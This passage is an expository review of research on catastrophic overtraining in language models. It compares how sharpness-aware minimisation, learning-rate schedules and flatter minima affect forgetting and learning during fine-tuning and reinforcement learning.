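Real models don't always follow this pattern. With the learning rate tuned for each checkpoint, the small models eventually got worse at the fine-tuning task in two of six cases, both classification tasks. In four of the six, they lost more of their pretraining ability. OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, the skill fine-tuning was supposed to teach. Overtraining can therefore reduce learning, but it more often increases forgetting.

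### Comparing frontiers of learning and forgetting

If long pretraining makes the weights sensitive to change, pretraining towards flatter minima might prevent the damage. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Watts, Li and colleagues, is the main test of this idea.

One fine-tuning run is weak evidence of how adaptable a pretrained model is, because the result depends on the fine-tuning settings. For example, a low learning rate might give a fine-tuning loss of 2.70 and a pretraining loss of 3.5, while a higher rate might give 2.62 and 3.9, which means the model learned more but also forgot more. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model many times and compared the models' frontiers. A model's frontier is the set of its results that none of its other runs beat on both losses.

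They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text (100 to 3,200 tokens per weight). They used either the standard optimiser, AdamW, or AdamW with SAM at ρ = 0.05. AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. They tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gives AdamW an advantage. They then fine-tuned each model with AdamW on five datasets covering code, school mathematics, university-style mathematics questions, instructions and music, at 43 learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.01.

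SAM gave a better trade-off between fine-tuning loss and pretraining loss across the model sizes, token budgets and datasets. The largest reported gain came from the 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of program code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss rose by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by about 65% with AdamW and 11% with SAM. Gains were smallest for the instruction dataset, perhaps because its text is closest to the pretraining data, so fine-tuning on it changes the weights in less harmful ways.

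SAM's advantage on code grew as pretraining went from 12 to 192 billion tokens, so SAM helped most where overtraining was worst. The advantage was also larger in the two bigger models than in the smallest.

SAM models at 20 and 60 million weights had a somewhat higher pretraining loss than their AdamW counterparts, so a simpler explanation might be that SAM just slows training, which then ends before the model becomes fragile. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss. They chose a fine-tuning loss that every model could reach, then recorded, for each model, the least forgetting among the runs that reached it. If three models had best fine-tuning losses of 2.60, 2.62 and 2.65, for example, the target would be 2.65.

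SAM models still forgot less. On the code, music and university-style mathematics data, AdamW models began to do worse after fine-tuning once their pretraining loss fell to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the range tested. Early stopping therefore doesn't explain the result.

SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so an earlier version of the study also trained SAM on half as many tokens to equalise the total. SAM still often matched or beat AdamW, particularly in the larger models. Models pretrained with SAM also had a better frontier than models pretrained with AdamW when fine-tuning used elastic weight consolidation, a method designed to prevent forgetting.

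### Learning rates as a control on sharpness

Like SAM, a higher learning rate η should lead to a flatter minimum, because in the edge-of-stability picture sharpness settles near 2/η. Watts and colleagues raised the peak learning rate in the 60-million-weight model and found that the frontier on code improved with every increase, even after the pretraining loss began to worsen. The highest rate they tried was ten times the one that gave the best pretrained model.

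The learning rate at the end of pretraining matters too. Developers usually lower it, which is called annealing, because this reduces the pretraining loss. Watts and colleagues held the rate constant for most of training and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak over a final phase of varying length. Annealing for 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing for 5%, the shortest phase they tried, gave the best frontier on code.

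Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed annealing altogether in models with one and eight billion weights. They compared a constant rate with three kinds of declining schedule and swept the fine-tuning learning rate for each model:

| Model | Pretraining loss compared with the best declining schedule | Average score after fine-tuning compared with the best declining schedule |
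|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion weights | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |

Pretraining with a constant learning rate left the model in a flatter region and made it worse before fine-tuning but slightly better afterward. Yano and colleagues conclude that flatter minima support adaptability. Their final score, though, averages one test of instruction following with tests of general knowledge and truthfulness, so a model could score higher because it learned more from fine-tuning or because it kept more of what it already knew.

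Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, give almost the opposite account of how flatness affects learning. They too find that lowering the learning rate in pretraining raises sharpness, which worsens forgetting. But they describe the sharper, overtrained models as shifted towards plasticity, more prone to learn new features and to lose old ones. On this account, a flat minimum helps because it makes the model less prone to change.

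Part of their evidence comes from fine-tuning four models, each with a billion weights, at different learning rates and comparing runs at the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Higher learning rates left the models worse at six general tasks and rotated their internal representations further from those of the pretrained models. Within a single step, this rotation grew in proportion to the step size, while the fall in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representations by 0.02 radians, and a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and rotates them by 0.04. Lowering the loss by 0.30 takes three small steps with a total rotation of 0.06, or two long ones with a total of 0.08, so the model forgets more with the long steps.

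To connect this to sharpness, Rofin and colleagues trained a small linear network that began with pretrained features. Runs that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more of the features that the new task didn't need. They attribute this to sharp models training closer to the limit of stability, where gradient descent tends to replace features instead of making small adjustments to them. They caution that nobody has proved that large language models follow edge-of-stability dynamics, since these models are trained with small batches, mostly new data and adaptive optimisers.

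Declining learning rates also make the original OLMo-1B result harder to interpret. All of the published checkpoints came from one run, so checkpoints with more pretraining also had lower learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed this difference in their small models by annealing the learning rate to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the token budget. The final learning rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, although longer runs also spend more steps at low rates.

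If the model becomes fragile during annealing, SAM may be needed only then. Watts and colleagues trained a 60-million-weight model with AdamW and switched to SAM for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate fell. This gave a better frontier on code than using AdamW throughout, and it added about 10% to the computation, compared with about 100% for using SAM throughout. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image networks, where C-Flat helped more in the last quarter of training than in the first.

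### A model with a billion weights

Watts and colleagues repeated this late use of SAM at a larger scale. They took OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and continued training for another 50 billion with a declining learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 across ten benchmarks compared with 43.2 for the AdamW model.

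They next fine-tuned both models on four datasets, choosing settings that gave similar fine-tuning losses, and measured how far the average benchmark score fell. SAM reduced the fall by 31% on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, by 22% on StackMathQA, the university-style mathematics questions, and by 35% on Tülu-3, the instruction dataset. They measured both models' falls from 43.2, so SAM's lower starting score counted as forgetting, which slightly understates its benefit.

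Watts and colleagues conclude that SAM did not reduce forgetting on the fourth dataset, MusicPile. When presenting the experiment, they describe the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but they give no percentage for MusicPile, and their appendix plots its frontiers without numbers. The conclusion is the safer reading because it names the exception explicitly. The exception is surprising, because music was one of the datasets on which SAM helped most in the small models.

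The benchmark average can also depend heavily on one benchmark. When Watts and colleagues rounded the weights of both models to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, the AdamW model's average score fell to 38.9 and the SAM model's to 40.6. The SAM model's drop was 40% smaller. But GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accounts for about four fifths of the gap between those two scores. On it, the AdamW model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, the SAM model's average lead after rounding was only about 0.4 points.

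The model learns nothing when its weights are rounded, so SAM's advantage after rounding can only come from the model's resistance to changes in its weights. In the small models, SAM also limited the damage from random noise. The same resistance would reduce forgetting in fine-tuning, however fast the model learned.

### Curvature along the fine-tuning direction

The forgetting bound from earlier work on continual learning uses the sharpest direction, but fine-tuning need not move the weights that way. Watts and colleagues therefore measured the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction that fine-tuning actually took. For a movement Δ and a Hessian H, this directional curvature is

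κ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

and the predicted rise in the pretraining loss is ½‖Δ‖²κ. In the bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, a movement of length 0.1 that goes 0.06 along the steep axis and 0.08 along the shallow one has a directional curvature of 100 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64, or about 37. The loss rises by about 0.18, compared with 0.5 if the whole movement had followed the steep axis.

When models were fine-tuned on code at a fixed learning rate, the directional curvature grew with more pretraining. It grew more slowly with SAM than with AdamW and was always lower. SAM has no access to the fine-tuning data during pretraining, so it could have flattened many directions and still missed the ones that fine-tuning uses. The curvature also fell steadily as the peak learning rate in pretraining rose.

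The quadratic prediction usually overestimated the damage, so it served as a rough upper limit. It was accurate for short pretraining, low fine-tuning learning rates and models trained with SAM. It overestimated the damage more for long pretraining, high fine-tuning rates and AdamW, the conditions that produce the most forgetting. The curvature at the starting point explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

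Watts and colleagues infer that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss rather than by limiting how far the weights move. Lower curvature alone doesn't show this, because the weights could also move less. The paper also points out that the direction depends on both the pretrained model and its fine-tuning run, so the measure isn't a property of the pretrained model alone.

### How much more the models learn

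The forgetting bound already predicts less forgetting at a flat minimum, so the evidence for plasticity has to come from the fine-tuning loss. In the earlier version of their paper, Watts and colleagues report that SAM models reached a strictly lower fine-tuning loss than AdamW models, and conclude that SAM models can learn more. They say this about the 60-million-weight model trained on 192 billion tokens. They do not give the size of the gap, and they do not repeat the claim in the fuller version.

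On code, the plotted frontiers of both optimisers cover fine-tuning losses from about 2.6 to 2.7, while the pretraining loss after fine-tuning ranges from about 3.5 to 4.5. Any advantage one optimiser has in learning is therefore around 0.1 at most, roughly 4% of the loss, compared with a difference of 0.4 in forgetting.

One strength of the fine-tuning loss as evidence is that each model's learning rate was chosen from 43 options, so a sharp model could be trained with short steps and a flat one with long steps. The lower loss therefore can't be a side effect of one learning rate that happened to suit SAM.

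The lower loss is also hard to interpret as plasticity for other reasons. Watts and colleagues measure it on held-out text, and a model that keeps more of its general language ability will predict that text better, including the comments and variable names in code. The loss therefore partly reflects what the model remembers, not just what it learns. They compare final losses, so some of the gap could have existed before fine-tuning began. They don't compare the models with a freshly initialised network, but that would be a poor baseline here, since 10 million tokens of fine-tuning are only useful because of pretraining.

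A lower fine-tuning loss for the same amount of forgetting is a different kind of gain. It helps developers who can tolerate only a small loss of general ability, because they can train a flat model for longer or with larger steps. As with gradient projection and replay, the gain disappears if nothing limits forgetting.

The one-billion-weight experiment by Watts and colleagues and the comparison at equal pretraining loss both matched fine-tuning losses by design, so neither can show whether language models trained to flatter minima are easier to fine-tune.

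How fine-tuning begins also affects the result. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests two alternatives to the usual abrupt switch to instruction data: gradually blending from the pretraining loss to the new one, and mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into fine-tuning. Both kept strong performance on the instruction task and reduced the damage from overtraining. This agrees with Liu and Mou's finding that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually. A model that seems hard to fine-tune may therefore only have trouble with an abrupt switch, in which case sharpness at the end of pretraining is one of several factors that affect how easily it can be fine-tuned.

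### Equal pretraining loss, different results

The idea that flatness improves fine-tuning is older than the work on overtraining. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether two models with the same pretraining loss are equally useful for later tasks. No model reaches the lowest possible loss on real text, so they generated artificial text from sources whose true probabilities they could compute, including a random grammar and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. A large enough model could come very close to the lowest possible loss on this text.

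Models that reached the same minimum pretraining loss still differed on later classification tasks. Training for longer after the loss stopped falling improved performance on these tasks, as did using a larger model. Liu and colleagues also trained some models with an extra objective designed to worsen later performance without changing the pretraining loss, and these did worse than models trained normally.

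Among models with the same pretraining loss, the flatter ones did better on the later tasks. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, which is 101 for the bowl. They also proved that small-batch gradient descent tends toward flatter solutions among those with the lowest pretraining loss. In a simplified language of matched brackets, they proved that the flattest model learns the most useful features.

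This is better evidence about learning than the frontiers are, because the score measures only performance on the new task, not memory of the old one. But the differences remained when Liu and colleagues froze the model and trained only a new classifier on top of it. A frozen model's weights don't change, so their ability to change can't explain the differences. The flatter models had better features for these tasks, which is a separate advantage from plasticity.

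The result also seems to conflict with catastrophic overtraining, since extra pretraining helped. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web text rarely converges, so the two studies describe different stages of training. Another difference is that the 2022 classification tasks did not test whether the model retained its pretraining data, which is where overtrained models usually degrade most.

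### Sharpness-aware reinforcement learning for reasoning

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. This raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model produces. When both models get hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original model sometimes solves more problems than the trained one.

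Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, applied SAM at regular intervals during this training. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights and 7,500 mathematics problems, then tested it on five sets of competition and textbook problems. The table divides the test problems by whether the model could solve them before and after training:

| Problems solved | Ordinary training (%) | Training with SAM (%) |
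|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| Only before | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Only after | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Never | 30.6 | 29.7 |

The original model could solve 64.0% of the problems. Ordinary training lowered this to 63.1%, and training with SAM raised it to 67.5%. As in the frontiers for code, most of the 4.4-point difference between the two trained models comes from retention. SAM gained 3.5 points by preserving the model's ability to solve problems it could already solve, and 0.9 points on new ones.

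SAM did not help the model learn its training task faster. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt was 15.2% with SAM and 15.6% without it. In a test on short programming problems, ordinary training raised this chance from 42.3% to 56.7%, and SAM raised it to 54.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the success rate fell from 91.5% to 85.6% with ordinary training and to 89.6% with SAM.

Training with SAM produced a much flatter model. Small random changes to its weights raised the loss by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.44 after ordinary training. On the mathematics tests, the average success rate over 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, but the confidence intervals from three runs overlapped. Kim and colleagues also centred the gradients and adjusted SAM's radius to the difficulty of each problem, so the gains may not all come from flatness.

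Retaining rare solutions could still help a model learn later, because this kind of training can reinforce a correct answer only if the model writes it. With six answers per problem, as in these experiments, a correct answer with a probability of 1% appears at least once about 6% of the time. If training has lowered its probability to 0.1%, it appears about 0.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that SAM kept more probability on rare correct answers, but they trained each model in a single phase and did not test whether it then learned a second set of problems faster.
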